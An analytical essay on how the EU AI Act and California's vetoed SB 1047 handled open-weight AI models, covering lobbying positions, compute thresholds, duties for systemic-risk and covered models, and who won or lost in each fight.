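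Two European start-ups campaigned as challengers to these companies. Aleph Alpha, from Germany, argued in its lobbying papers that the law should regulate applications of AI but not models. Mistral AI, founded in France in spring 2023, opened a Brussels lobbying office that summer. According to Corporate Europe Observatory's *Big Tech lobbying should not derail the AI Act*, the company put Cédric O, a former French minister for digital affairs, in charge of EU relations. O wrote that the proposed rules would in effect prevent European language models from emerging. He also helped start an open letter in which 150 European companies complained of disproportionate costs and liability. As a minister in 2022, he had said that Europe needed more regulation, even if its rules differed from those in the United States.

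Mistral's campaign differed from that of the six open-source groups, though the two are easy to confuse because Mistral publishes the weights of some of its models. The six groups accepted basic duties for foundation models and asked for relief where a developer lacked money or control over later use. Cédric O's argument was about European competitiveness and would apply equally to a closed model. The distinction is imperfect, since GitHub, which signed the joint paper, belongs to Microsoft, and Hugging Face is also a company with a commercial interest in open models.

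### The Spanish tiers and the November breakdown

In October 2023 Spain, which then held the Council's presidency, proposed sorting foundation models into tiers. According to the European AI Forum's *Regulation of Foundation Models / General Purpose AI in the EU AI Act* (2023), all foundation models would meet certain transparency requirements, and "very capable" ones would meet additional ones. Negotiators were considering regular outside vetting, independent audits and a strategy for reducing risks for the very capable models. The Future Society, an AI governance non-profit, estimated that about ten developers would fall into this category.

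This plan resembled the requests from RCG and the six open-source groups. Companies were less united. On 13 October Microsoft asked for the law to cover only the most capable models, but a few days later Google asked negotiators to reject the tier for those models. Google compared the tier to inspecting how a car is built instead of crash-testing it.

In November France, Germany and Italy came out against binding rules for foundation models, and Parliament's negotiators walked out of a meeting. In a joint paper obtained by news outlets, the three governments proposed codes of conduct with no sanctions at first, according to Euractiv's *France, Germany, Italy push for ‘mandatory self-regulation’ for foundation models* (2023). Developers would also publish "model cards", short data sheets covering a model's intended uses and the results of studies on bias (Agence Europe, *France, Germany and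 Italy unite to oppose rules on foundation models*). Like Aleph Alpha, the governments argued that the risk lay in how people applied AI.

The Future of Life Institute's *Protect the EU AI Act* (2023) replied that companies could ignore a voluntary code. It noted that the Commission could not stop X, formerly Twitter, from leaving the EU's code on disinformation. Model cards had existed since 2019 and relied on the developer's own assessment. The institute also cited the European Digital SME Alliance, which had objected on behalf of 45,000 enterprises to leaving the burden with application developers. Small firms therefore had interests on both sides, since start-ups that train models gain from light rules, while those that buy access to models may want their suppliers to be accountable.

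The institute said the governments' proposal exempted foundation models "entirely". This is a slight overstatement, because developers would still have had to publish model cards, but that duty would probably have changed little because nobody could have enforced it. Technology trade associations, by contrast, objected to the proposed rules for general-purpose AI and foundation models, complaining in DOT Europe's *Why Proposed Regulations Miss the Mark on Tech Neutrality and Risk-Based Control* (2023) that the definitions were unclear.

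About a week and a half after the talks broke down, the Mozilla Foundation tried to mediate by publishing what it called a "third way", which combined the tiers with exceptions in justified cases. A small company or research non-profit that released an advanced open model could apply for a waiver from certain duties. The regulator could then review the case before granting relief, whereas under an automatic exemption it might never hear of the model. But a volunteer project might not have the staff to apply or the patience to wait for a decision. Mozilla insisted that voluntary commitments had repeatedly failed, so its compromise was well short of what the three governments wanted.

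### Anti-monopoly groups and catastrophic-risk advocates

In the November dispute, Corporate Europe Observatory and the Future of Life Institute were in effect on the same side. Both wanted binding duties and outside checks for the companies that build the models, and neither trusted voluntary codes. They also used each other's arguments. Brakel and Uuk wrote that the cost of building such systems had already limited innovation to major corporations, and that these companies could afford to comply. The Observatory quoted The Future Society's warning that developers were racing to build models they themselves called dangerous.

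The argument about concentrated power therefore supported regulation in the EU. Mozilla later used a similar argument against California's SB 1047. One likely reason for the difference is that Europeans who worried about concentration saw American companies as the dominant developers and European firms mainly as their customers. On that view, rules for developers would restrain the American companies and protect the European ones.

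The two groups agreed more on demands than on reasons. The Observatory wrote that the focus on existential risk was "useful to Big Tech firms", since it gave them access to politicians and drew attention away from harm that AI was already causing. Its examples of that harm included welfare algorithms that had led to false fraud accusations against thousands of people, and the energy that large models consume. The Future of Life Institute also mentioned discrimination but put more weight on weapons and unpredictable systems. In December, the negotiators agreed on a text that kept strict duties only for the most capable models. Such a text would satisfy RCG's narrower demand but disappoint the Observatory.

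### How the final rule works

A compromise text was circulating by 7 December. Coulter, Mukherjee and Foo reported for Reuters, in *EU's AI Act could exclude open-source models from regulation*, that it exempted open-source models with some exceptions. Open Future's *Final compromise language on GPAI systems and open source emerges* (2023) added that open models would still have to meet the duties for "systemic" models. Parliament and the member states reached a deal after about 36 hours of talks.

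The final Act applies in four steps. It sets the duties, and the European Commission's *Guidelines on the scope of the obligations for general-purpose AI models* (2025) explain how the Commission interprets them.

1. *Decide whether the model is general-purpose.* The Commission's rough test is training computation above 10²³ FLOP and an ability to generate language, or to turn text into images or video. A chess program does not count, however much computation went into it.
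2. *Apply the duties for all general-purpose models.* Developers must document the model, inform companies that build on it, adopt a copyright policy and publish a summary of the training data.
3. *Check whether the model is open.* If it is, the developer does not have to write the documentation for regulators or for other companies.
4. *Check for systemic risk.* If the model is among the most capable, the open-source exemption ends and further safety duties begin.

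| Duty | Closed model without systemic risk | Open model without systemic risk | Any model with systemic risk |
|---|---|---|---|
| Technical documentation for regulators | Yes | No | Yes |
| Information for companies that build on the model | Yes | No | Yes |
| A representative in the EU, for foreign developers | Yes | No | Yes |
| Copyright policy | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Public summary of training data | Yes | Yes | Yes |
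| Safety testing, risk reduction, incident reports and cybersecurity | No | No | Yes |

The European Commission's *Recital 104*, part of the Act's explanatory preamble, explains the exemption. When a developer publishes a model's weights, architecture and instructions, outsiders can learn much of what the documentation would have contained. They still cannot tell what data the developer used or whether the developer respected copyright, so the duties covering training data and copyright remain. The recital says openness is not a sufficient reason to exempt models with systemic risk. This makes sense because publishing the weights lets other people test a model but does not ensure that anyone has tested it before release.

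Under *Article 51* of the AI Act, a model has **systemic risk** if it has high-impact capabilities. The law presumes that it does if its training took more than 10²⁵ FLOP. The European Commission can also designate a model below that threshold if its capabilities or impact are equivalent. The developer of a model above the threshold must notify the Commission within two weeks, but can argue that the model does not belong in the category. According to the Commission's *General Purpose AI Models in the AI Act* (2024), legislators chose the initial threshold to capture the most advanced models, which only a handful of companies were then developing.

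The threshold spares more open models than the Act's wording might suggest. Developers of the leading open-weight models that Epoch AI places below it keep the exemption if their licences qualify and the Commission does not designate the models. A qualifying developer outside Europe, such as DeepSeek or Z.ai in China, would not need a representative in the EU, so regulators would have no local contact for some of the most capable open models.

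The Act is milder on derivative models than a rule that makes the original developer answer for every later change. The European Commission's *General FAQ* says that someone who modifies a model takes on a developer's duties only if the modification uses more than a third of the original training computation, and even then must document only the changes. But developers of systemic-risk models must assess and reduce risks from the use of their models. A developer that releases such a model openly therefore still has a duty concerning copies it cannot monitor.

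### Who claimed victory

The European start-ups were content with the final Act. Arthur Mensch, who runs Mistral, told *Le Monde* that it was "perfectly manageable for us", and Jonas Andrulis of Aleph Alpha said that much work had brought significant late improvements. Corporate Europe Observatory (2024) quoted both men as evidence that start-ups and large companies had captured the law. It called the deal a major victory for Big Tech because it left out most of the binding duties that Parliament had proposed, such as checks on fundamental rights.

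A comparison with the original requests gives a more mixed result.

| Group | Main request | Outcome |
|---|---|---|
| Future of Life Institute | Article 28b duties for all general-purpose systems, with outside certification | Safety duties only for systemic-risk models, without compulsory outside certification |
| RCG | A top tier based on computation, with no open-source exemption | Granted |
| Six open-source groups | Basic duties for all models, heavier ones for some | Granted, with lighter basic duties than they had accepted |
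| Mozilla | Tiers, with waivers on application | Tiers, with an automatic exemption below systemic risk |
| Corporate Europe Observatory | Binding duties for foundation models, with outside checks | Mostly refused |
| Microsoft | Rules only for the most capable models | Partly granted |
| Google | No special tier for the most capable models | Refused |
| Aleph Alpha | Rules for applications only | Refused, though few duties fell on models of its size |

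RCG and the open-source groups came closest to getting what they wanted, although their concerns were opposite. The threshold suited both because RCG cared most about models that almost no open-source project could afford to train. The law is weak for models below the threshold. The six groups had been willing to accept risk assessment for every foundation model on the market, but the final Act requires it only for models with systemic risk.

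Mistral and Aleph Alpha were satisfied with the law, but that alone is poor evidence of capture. According to the Observatory, GPT-4 was the only model above the computation threshold in early 2024, so a law correctly aimed at the largest developers would also have pleased smaller ones. The Observatory has stronger evidence about access to government. Aleph Alpha met German ministers and state secretaries 12 times between June and November 2023, and the founder of Dust, another French start-up, boasted that the government had announced his idea a week after he suggested it.

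### The Microsoft and Mistral deal

In February 2024, weeks before Parliament's final vote on the Act, Mistral announced a partnership in which Microsoft would invest €15 million and Mistral would train and distribute its models on Microsoft's servers. Green members of Parliament asked the Commission to examine whether Mistral had acted as a front for Microsoft's lobbying, and the Commission said it would look into the partnership under competition law.

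The journalist Luca Bertuzzi asked whether Microsoft and Mistral had already been preparing their deal during the negotiations. He reported that many participants had noticed Microsoft, Google and others lobbying less towards the end, as Mistral was doing their "dirty work". But large companies had reason to let a sympathetic European start-up speak for them even without an agreement. Neither Bertuzzi's question nor the Observatory's account of it shows that Mistral lobbied on Microsoft's behalf.

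Mistral's deal with Microsoft still weakened the claim that lighter rules would protect an independent European challenger. Mistral would depend on Microsoft's servers to train its models and on Microsoft's help to reach customers. This dependence was a bigger problem than the size of the investment, since Mistral had raised €105 million within weeks of its founding. Exempting Mistral from duties on foundation models could not reduce the dependence, because it came from the cost of computing power.

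Fixed costs weigh more heavily on small developers, so there is still a general case for sparing them. That case does not justify the joint proposal by France, Germany and Italy, which would have let all foundation model developers regulate themselves, including OpenAI, Google and Meta. A threshold would spare small developers while still regulating those three companies.

### Open models under the guidelines and the Code of Practice

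The Act left much of the detail for later, and the Commission published its guidelines, after a public consultation, two weeks before the duties for general-purpose models began to apply on 2 August 2025. The Commission had suggested a lower computation threshold for counting a model as general-purpose. It raised the threshold to 10²³ FLOP because its examples of smaller models came from academic groups and research non-profits that had trained them only for research. The higher threshold helps groups such as EleutherAI more directly than the open-source exemption does, because developers have no duties under these rules for models that fall outside the definition.

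The guidelines count a larger model as open only if anyone can obtain, use, modify and redistribute it without paying. A licence fails this test if it allows only research or requires a separate agreement once a product exceeds a set number of users. Safety restrictions are acceptable if they are proportionate and do not unfairly single out particular groups. The developer may sell optional support, but it loses the exemption if it charges for commercial use or offers the model only on its own website with paid access or advertisements. The Commission also treats most collection of users' personal data as payment.

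These conditions make it harder for a wealthy company to advertise a model as open, claim the exemption and keep control through the licence. inno3, a French open-source consultancy, calls this "open washing" and names LLaMA and Mistral 7B-Instruct as examples. But inno3's *Open source and AI* also criticises the Act because an "open" developer does not have to publish its training data, so others may be unable to reproduce the model. Under the guidelines, developers still have to publish only a summary of that data. The guidelines also deny the exemption to developers that publish weights with modest commercial limits, though their models may be nearly as useful to researchers. Linux Foundation Europe's *What Open Source Developers Need to Know about the EU AI Act* warned developers that the exemptions "are not blank cheques".

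The voluntary General-Purpose AI Code of Practice gives developers a way to show that they comply with the Act. The Commission focuses on checking whether signatories keep their commitments, and it may count those commitments in their favour when it sets a fine. A company that doesn't sign must explain how else it complies and may receive more requests for information. For a qualifying open model without systemic risk, the Code is useful mainly for the copyright policy, because the developer has no documentation duties. For an open model with systemic risk, it can also help with the safety duties.

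Meta, which had published the weights of its Llama models, refused to sign the code of practice, as PPC Land's *Commission releases AI Act guidelines and Meta won't sign code of practice* (2025) reported. Meta still had to comply with the law, but it would have to demonstrate compliance in another way.

Parliament and the Council amended the AI Act in 2026, but the European Commission's *Article 53* (text as of 27 July 2026) still contains the open-source exemption, which does not cover models with systemic risk. Since 2 August 2026 the Commission has been able to demand information, evaluate models, require safety measures and impose fines. Developers of models released before August 2025, including open models, have until August 2027 to comply.

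The maximum fine is 3% of worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. A non-profit laboratory with a turnover of €2 million could therefore be fined up to €15 million, more than seven times its turnover. The Commission can impose smaller fines, but the possibility of the maximum gives small open developers a strong reason to make sure that their licence qualifies and their copyright policy complies.

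The Commission can also order a developer to withdraw a model from the market, but a developer that has published the weights can't recall copies other people have downloaded. For open models, the Commission's powers to demand information and test models are therefore most useful before the developer publishes the weights.

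## What did SB 1047 require, and how did its rules on open models change?

California's legislators also had to decide what a developer is responsible for once other people have downloaded its model's weights. The bill that Senator Wiener introduced on 7 February 2024 contained a shutdown requirement that no developer of open models could have met. By the time the legislature passed SB 1047 at the end of August, the requirement covered only copies under the developer's control. LegiScan's *Bill Texts* lists five amended versions from 5 June to 22 August alone. Governor Newsom vetoed the bill on 29 September, according to BillSponsor's *California Senate Bill 1047*, so no court ruled on what its clauses meant.

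### Covered models and critical harms

The final text, the California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 1047* (2024), applied to two kinds of "covered model". A newly trained model counted if its training took more than 10²⁶ FLOP and cost more than $100 million at average cloud prices. A fine-tuned model, made by training an existing covered model on further data, counted if the extra training took at least 3 × 10²⁵ FLOP and cost more than $10 million. Developers could use their own reasonable estimates of these costs. From 2027 a state agency would have reset the computing thresholds every year, but the dollar thresholds would have changed only with inflation.

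The February version, the California Legislature's *Safe and Secure Innovation for Frontier Artificial Intelligence Systems Act* (2024), covered models trained with more than 10²⁶ FLOP and any model likely to perform about as well as one trained on that scale in 2024. The performance clause would have applied to developers who reached the same ability with less computing. Staff of the Senate Judiciary Committee objected that it was unclear who would decide which performance tests counted. The June version dropped that clause and added a requirement that the model cost more than $100 million to train. Wiener had announced the cost test to show that he was not targeting start-ups, Transformer reported in *Wiener*. The new rule was easier to apply, but if computing became cheap enough, a dangerous model could cost less than $100 million to train and fall outside the bill until the legislature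 changed the figure.

The final bill still defined "critical harm" as mass casualties or damage on a comparable scale, but the details changed after June. A cyberattack now counted only if the model carried it out or gave precise instructions for it. The clause on models that act with little human supervision expanded from serious or violent felonies to any crime that requires intent, recklessness or gross negligence. The Future of Life Institute had asked Wiener to drop the $500 million minimum for cyberattacks and autonomous crimes because developers could hardly test in advance whether damage would reach that amount, but the minimum remained.

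The bill also contained a version of the marginal-risk test. Under the February text, a harm counted only if it would be "significantly more difficult" to cause without a covered model. Staff of the Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection thought this excused too much. If a robot stabbed several people, for instance, its maker could argue that a person with a knife could have done the same just as easily. The final text excluded only harm from information that an ordinary person could reasonably find elsewhere. Neither version let the developer of an open model argue that an equally large closed model offered the same help, although Kapoor and colleagues include closed models in the baseline for measuring marginal risk.

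### Duties from training to release and beyond

The final bill gave developers of covered models duties at three stages.

1. *Before training.* The developer had to protect the model against theft and misuse, build the ability to shut it down, and write a safety and security protocol. This document had to explain how the developer would test for critical harms, including those from modified versions, and when it would order a shutdown. The developer had to publish the protocol, leaving out trade secrets and dangerous details, and show the full text to California's Attorney General on request.
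2. *Before release.* The developer had to assess whether the model could cause or "materially enable" a critical harm, keep records detailed enough for outsiders to repeat the tests, and take reasonable care to add suitable safeguards. It could not release the model if an unreasonable risk remained. The same rules applied before a company used the model internally for anything beyond training and evaluation.
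3. *After release.* The developer had to review its safeguards every year, hire an outside auditor every year from 2026, and send the Attorney General an annual statement signed by a senior officer. It had 72 hours to report a safety incident, such as the theft of the weights.

These requirements did not amount to a licence, because no official had to approve a release. The June version came closer, since from 2028 it would have required developers to get a certificate from a state-accredited auditor before release. The final version moved the first audits two years earlier but dropped the certificate, so an auditor could criticise a developer but not block a release.

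The February draft's whistleblower rules protected only employees who told the Attorney General about violations. The final text also protected employees who reported a dangerous model, even if the developer had broken no law and the model was too small for the bill's other duties. Contractors and unpaid safety advisers had the same protection. These rules would have burdened open developers no more than closed ones.

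When a customer rented enough computing power to train a covered model, SB 1047 also required the cloud company to record who the customer was and what the computing was for, and to be able to switch off the customer's machines. The rule applied to clusters capable of 10²⁰ operations per second, which could in theory perform 10²⁶ operations in under 12 days.

The Attorney General could sue a developer for a penalty of up to 10% of the model's computing cost, or 30% for a repeat violation. The penalty applied only if the violation had caused death, injury, property damage or theft, or created an imminent threat to public safety. The February version had a similar condition for court orders against a developer. The final version applied the condition only to the penalty, so the Attorney General could apparently have asked a court to stop a risky release before anyone was harmed.

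### CalCompute and the lost pricing rule

The February bill required California's Department of Technology to hire consultants to create CalCompute, a public computing cluster meant to counter the concentration of power. Its main purposes would be research on the safe deployment of large models and fairer access to computing power, so it could have served safety researchers as well as start-ups. The Senate Judiciary Committee quoted figures from the *Washington Post*: Meta aimed to obtain 350,000 of the chips that large AI models need, while Stanford's language research group had 68. Even Chamber of Progress, which opposed the bill, praised the idea of a public cluster.

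The final version provided only for a plan for the computing cluster. A consortium of 14 people, drawn from groups such as universities, labour organisations and consumer advocates, would have had until the start of 2026 to design the cluster, preferably based at the University of California. Even the plan depended on funding from the legislature. The university could still have accepted private donations, despite the Future of Life Institute's warning about regulatory capture.

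The final text also dropped a rule that would have banned price discrimination and required uniform published prices. That left little in the bill to counter concentration except an unfunded plan, which would not by itself give anyone computing power.

### How the open-model clauses changed

The June column shows the amendments that the Assembly committee proposed for its hearing on 18 June.

| Clause | As introduced, February | As amended, June | As passed, August | Objection answered |
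|---|---|---|---|---|
| Shutdown | All copies and derivative models, on any person's computers | The covered model, and derivatives the developer controls | Only models and derivatives the developer controls | Open developers cannot stop copies they do not hold |
| Fine-tuned models | Remain derivatives however much training someone adds | Become new covered models at 3 × 10²⁵ FLOP | Same, but only if the fine-tuning also costs over $10 million | The original developer would answer for models that others had largely remade |
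| Standard for the safety protocol | "Reasonable assurance" | The same, defined as less than certainty | "Reasonable care" | Developers cannot vouch for what other people do |

Legislators revised the shutdown clause several times. The 5 June version limited it to machines held by the original developer or a cloud company. It also exempted models that users had obtained under a standard licence without negotiation, which describes most open licences. The California Chamber of Commerce said the exemption was hard to interpret and did not go far enough. The Assembly committee then introduced the simpler test of control, and explained that developers could build the shutdown into their hardware instead of the model. The committee's list of what had to be shut down still included "a covered model" without saying whose, but the final text resolved the ambiguity.

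In the 5 June version, a fine-tuned model stopped being a derivative once someone had added more than 25% of the original computation. The committee replaced that percentage with a fixed threshold of 3 × 10²⁵ FLOP. This is 30% of the computation for a model trained with 10²⁶ FLOP, close to the old threshold, but only 3% for one trained with 10²⁷ FLOP. As models grew, responsibility would therefore have passed to the modifier after a much smaller share of added computation.

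The committee's staff doubted that an original developer could guarantee a model's safety even after further training up to the fixed figure. They noted OpenAI's statement that its models' behaviour starts to change after 50 to 100 training examples, or roughly 200,000 tokens (pieces of text). According to leaked and possibly unreliable figures, GPT-4 was originally trained on 13 trillion tokens, about 65 million times as many. The comparison suggests that a model could become unsafe long before the law treated it as another developer's, although a change in behaviour is not the same as a dangerous ability.

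A careful developer has a better defence under "reasonable care" than under "reasonable assurance" if something still goes wrong, because "reasonable care" concerns the developer's conduct rather than the result. The final bill listed what a court should consider, including how the developer's protocol compared with those of developers of similarly powerful models. That comparison could have hurt an open developer if the others were closed companies that monitored their users. Fortune (2024) reported that Wiener acknowledged his late amendments did not concede every point the industry had raised.

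One June amendment made the bill stricter for both open and closed developers. Until then, a developer was exempt from most duties if it could give reasonable assurance that its model would have no hazardous abilities. The Chamber of Commerce called this a catch-22, because the developer had to decide whether a model qualified before training it, but could test the model only by training it. The committee solved this by removing the exemption, so every developer of a covered model had to write a protocol and assess the risks.

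### A released model, a modified copy and an attack

Suppose the bill had become law. A developer spends $200 million on computing to train a model with 2 × 10²⁶ FLOP, then publishes the weights. Another firm fine-tunes the model and publishes its own version. An attacker gets precise instructions from that version and uses them to do $600 million of damage to a water system. At the developer's price, $1 million buys 10²⁴ FLOP, so the fine-tuning firm's legal position depends on its spending as follows.

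| Spending on fine-tuning | Computation | Status of the modified model | The firm's duties as a developer |
|---|---|---|---|
| $4 million | 4 × 10²⁴ FLOP | Unclear, probably a derivative | None |
| $12 million | 1.2 × 10²⁵ FLOP | Derivative | None |
| $35 million | 3.5 × 10²⁵ FLOP | New covered model | All of them |

The firm that spends $12 million is still not a developer, because it has passed the cost test but not the computation test.

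The firm that spends $4 million owes nothing under SB 1047, although victims could still sue it under ordinary law, and the attacker is liable for the attack. The original developer doesn't control the modified copy, so it need not shut that copy down and probably need not report the attack. Its main duties applied before it published the weights, when it had to test for the risks of later modification and take reasonable care to prevent critical harms from the model and its derivatives.

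The Attorney General could therefore sue the original developer, but the attack alone would not prove a violation. The state would have to show that the developer had been careless, for example by ignoring tests in which fine-tuning produced a capable hacking tool. The maximum penalty for a first violation would be $20 million. The bill also allowed damages, which had no set limit and could be far larger. A licence making the fine-tuning firm responsible would probably not protect the developer, because the bill voided contract terms that shifted this liability to users.

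A drafting problem complicates the $4 million case. The final definition of a derivative included fine-tuned copies only if the fine-tuning cost more than $10 million. Read literally, the bill treated a copy fine-tuned for less as neither a derivative nor a new covered model. Legislators can hardly have intended to leave out the modifications that are easiest to make. A court would probably have filled the gap, because the bill called for a liberal reading in line with its purposes. The state could also have argued that the published original, which was certainly a covered model, had materially enabled the attack.

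The bill did not define "materially enabled", so its meaning was uncertain. The original developer might escape liability if the attacker could have carried out the attack with older tools. The developer might also argue that the dangerous ability came from the other firm's training data.

If the firm had spent $35 million, it would have become the developer of a new covered model, and would have needed its own protocol and audits and faced its own liability. The Assembly committee said that responsibility shifted at this point to whoever modified the model. However, the final text did not clear the original developer of all blame, and it required that developer to consider in its testing whether its model could help create another dangerous one.

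### Did the final bill restrict open release?

The argument that SB 1047 directly restricted open models rests on its ban on releasing a covered model that posed an unreasonable risk. Only a closed developer can monitor its users, so it might have been legal to sell access to a sufficiently dangerous model but illegal to publish its weights. In practice, the ban would have affected open models first, although it never mentioned them.

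A second view is that the bill discouraged open releases through liability. Even if a release was legal, the developer could not have been sure that it was, and it could not recall the weights or transfer the liability. The developer also had to hire an auditor every year, with no stated end date. A cautious developer's lawyers might well have advised it to keep the weights private.

Wiener's defenders could answer that the bill hardly restricted open models. No model that existed in June 2024 came near the compute threshold. The shutdown duty no longer applied to downloaded copies, and people who did modest fine-tuning had no duties under the bill. As the Senate Judiciary Committee noted, California law already made people liable for injuries caused by a lack of ordinary care. Victims could therefore have sued a careless developer of an open model without SB 1047.

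This defence is convincing for almost every open-source developer of 2024, since they could not afford to train a covered model. It is weaker for a company like Meta, which might soon have trained one and published the weights. The liability view seems the most accurate for such a company, because it would have faced legal uncertainty from its first covered model, whereas the ban would have applied only once a model was dangerous enough. The ban would probably have mattered more over time, as models became more capable and their safeguards remained easy to remove.

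Legislators could have reduced the doubt by specifying tests that an open developer could pass before releasing a model. The final bill left such details to guidance from the Government Operations Agency. The agency had until January 2027 to issue the guidance, a year after developers could first face penalties.

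## Why did groups concerned with AI risk take both sides on SB 1047, and what did it change?

Three groups sponsored SB 1047 for different reasons. The Center for AI Safety Action Fund wanted developers to test for catastrophic risks. Encode Justice wanted AI companies to be accountable for their products, as other manufacturers are. Economic Security California Action wanted the state to offer an alternative to the few companies that dominate AI. Mozilla, EleutherAI, Hugging Face and the AI Alliance also said they wanted safe AI, but they expected the bill to discourage developers from publishing model weights.

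### What the sponsors wanted

Nathan Calvin, senior policy counsel at the Center for AI Safety Action Fund, told KQED that people could support the bill without believing that AI might turn on humanity. He said it was enough to worry that hackers or foreign states would use AI to take down infrastructure or design biological weapons.

Encode Justice compared AI with ordinary goods. Its vice president, Sunny Gandhi, argued in The Markup's *Why Silicon Valley Is Trying So Hard to Kill This AI Bill* that technology firms were fighting the bill because they had little experience of liability, which almost every other American industry accepts. The comparison works well for a company that sells access to a closed model, but less well for an open model, because other people can modify it after its release.

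Economic Security California Action cared most about CalCompute, the planned public computing cluster. *Landmark CA legislation would create ‘public cloud’ allowing equitable AI access* (2024), the group's press release from the day after Wiener introduced the bill, put the cluster first and safety tests second, and also welcomed the rule on fair and transparent pricing. Scott Alexander, a blogger who supported the bill, wrote in Astral Codex Ten that the group's parent organisation had come up with CalCompute, and that "some kind of deal" had apparently combined its wishes with those of the catastrophic-risk advocates. He relied on anonymous supporters of the bill, so the deal is plausible but unconfirmed.

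If there was a deal, Economic Security California Action got much less from it than it had hoped. By August the bill had lost its pricing rule and kept CalCompute only as a plan. Teri Olle, the group's director, still claimed in *Assembly Advances SB1047 Positioning California as the Leader in AI Safety* (2024) that the bill "democratizes access to AI development", which overstated what a plan could do. Her stronger argument was that Newsom should sign the bill so that a few chief executives and their investors could not decide for everyone else what was safe. On this view, safety rules limit corporate power even if they leave market shares unchanged.

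Other supporters had different reasons. The sponsors' joint press release, *Governor Newsom Vetoes AI Safety Bill SB 1047, Disappointing Advocates* (2024), listed trade unions, the National Organization for Women and more than 120 employees of frontier AI companies among the bill's supporters. Encode Justice had also recruited Hollywood actors, and Dean Ball, a policy researcher who opposed the bill, complained that some of them dismissed catastrophic risk altogether and simply disliked AI.

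Daniel Kokotajlo, who had resigned from OpenAI that year, valued the bill's whistleblower protections. He believed they would have prevented or exposed a 2022 incident in which, by his account, Microsoft gave a few thousand users in India an early OpenAI model without approval. The Markup noticed that Meta, Microsoft and Google said little about whistleblowers in their long letters to legislators. Mozilla and its allies had praised CalCompute, so the two sides were fighting mainly over the duties that came with building and releasing a model.

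### The objections of Mozilla, EleutherAI and Hugging Face

The three organisations raised concerns about the bill in their letter of 8 August but did not ask legislators to reject it. They argued that the law should assign duties according to each party's ability to cause or prevent harm. They thought making developers control their users would seriously damage users' privacy.

This principle is sensible, but it supports part of the bill. Only the developer can test a model before publication, so the duty to do so falls on the right party. The amended shutdown duty also fitted the principle, so open-source proponents had most reason to fear liability for a careless release.

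In their letter, Mozilla, EleutherAI and Hugging Face (2024) also said they expected start-ups and universities to exceed the bill's compute thresholds soon. They objected that a new state agency would have broad freedom to decide which models the bill covered, and wanted the law to require the agency to update its criteria as models proved harmless.

The bill's defenders could fairly answer that a start-up that passed the compute threshold would still be exempt unless its training run cost more than $100 million, a figure the agency could not change. In June, the Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection had also drafted language requiring the agency to aim the definition each year at the models that posed the greatest risk, after hearing from the open-source community among others. That language did not guarantee that the thresholds would rise, so Mozilla's objection was valid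 but minor.

### How Mozilla's position changed

Mozilla proposed amendments on 8 August, but at the end of the month it asked Newsom for an alternative. In between, legislators had replaced the "reasonable assurance" standard, which the three organisations had called open-ended. Mozilla acknowledged "many of the positive changes" in its later statement. It singled out only the provision on thresholds, which a Board of Frontier Models would now oversee.

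The legislative calendar explains much of the apparent hardening in Mozilla's views. Until the legislature voted, a group with objections could ask for changes. Afterwards Newsom could only sign the bill, veto it or let it become law without his signature, so a group that still had serious objections had to accept the bill, oppose it or keep quiet.

However, Mozilla chose to speak when it could have kept quiet. In August it had also criticised the bill in Semafor, The Hill and the San Francisco Examiner. Mozilla made the final statement alone, so the statement is not evidence that EleutherAI or Hugging Face wanted a veto.

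The AI Alliance opposed the bill from May and never softened its position. It asked legislators to regulate risky uses of AI instead of model development. If legislators insisted on regulating models, it wanted three changes: an exemption that open developers could realistically obtain for low-risk models, duties limited to situations the developer controlled, and explicit exceptions for open-source models. Legislators limited the shutdown duty in June, removed the exemption instead of fixing it, and added no general exception for open source.

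In a later statement, the AI Alliance said that it still had concerns and that a veto would allow a more balanced approach. It did not explain which of the amended clauses it still objected to. Hugging Face was a member of the Alliance, but the statement does not show what the company would have said on its own.

### Would the bill have harmed safety research?

Mozilla and the AI Alliance both argued that the bill would make AI less safe. Open weights let outsiders look for flaws, and the Alliance added that their findings can also help secure closed models. If liability discouraged developers from publishing their strongest models, outside researchers would have to study weaker ones or rely on whatever access large companies granted them.

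Wiener replied that the bill covered only the most expensive models, and the Alliance admitted that nobody had openly released a model trained with 10²⁶ FLOP. Safety research on open models could therefore have continued in 2025 much as before.

The reply does not cover later years, when the strongest open models might have crossed the threshold. Some dangerous behaviour may appear only in more capable models, and researchers without access to them could miss it. Mozilla and the Alliance identified a real drawback but did not show that it was large. Neither gave an example of safety research that required open weights on that scale or explained why supervised access would not be enough.

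Alexander explained why supporters accepted that drawback. If Meta published a powerful model and al-Qaeda fine-tuned it for terrorism, a law that regulated only the final user would depend on al-Qaeda obeying it. The example is extreme, but it shows why the sponsors placed duties on the original developer. Regulating uses instead of models, as the open-source groups preferred, is weakest in this case.

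Ion Stoica, a Berkeley professor and co-founder of the software company Databricks, predicted that if the bill passed, foreign open models, probably Chinese ones, would overtake American ones within a year. The bill was vetoed, yet the leading open-weight models that Britain's AI Security Institute tested in July 2026, GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek V4-Pro, were both Chinese. This suggests that other factors mattered more than the bill, though the bill might still have harmed American open models.

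### Anti-monopoly groups and large companies

The anti-monopoly groups that took a public position on SB 1047 supported it, even though opponents often claimed that the bill would entrench the largest companies. These groups included Economic Security California Action and Accountable Tech. Accountable Tech sponsored a petition for the bill with more than 7,000 signatures, and later called Newsom's veto "a massive giveaway to Big Tech companies".

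Accountable Tech had also signed a December 2023 letter from The Tech Oversight Project (2023) that urged the Biden administration to confront monopolists in AI. The American Economic Liberties Project and the Open Markets Institute signed it too, but the letter was about competition in general, so signing it doesn't show a position on SB 1047. The Assembly committee listed no anti-monopoly group among the bill's opponents in June. Mozilla used an anti-monopoly argument, but its main concern in this dispute was open source.

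The argument about large companies came mostly from industry. Chamber of Progress' *SB 1047 Pushes Tech Innovation out of CA* claimed that the bill burdened new models while sparing derivative models, which it said large companies favoured. This argument is weak because the largest companies also train the original models that others adapt, so they would have been the first to owe duties under the bill. Mozilla's worry that small firms would lose access to published weights was more plausible.

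Most of the large companies that took a position lobbied against the bill. Meta wrote that the bill would deter innovation and discourage the release of models like Llama, which users had downloaded more than 300 million times. Google warned that the bill would make California one of the world's least favourable places to develop AI. Fortune (2024) reported that OpenAI, the start-up incubator Y Combinator and the investment firm Andreessen Horowitz all had registered lobbyists working on the bill.

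Anthropic won several of the amendments it asked for, including one that removed the proposed Frontier Model Division, which would have reviewed developers' certificates and accredited auditors. It then decided the bill was good on balance. Elon Musk, the founder of xAI, said California should probably pass the bill.

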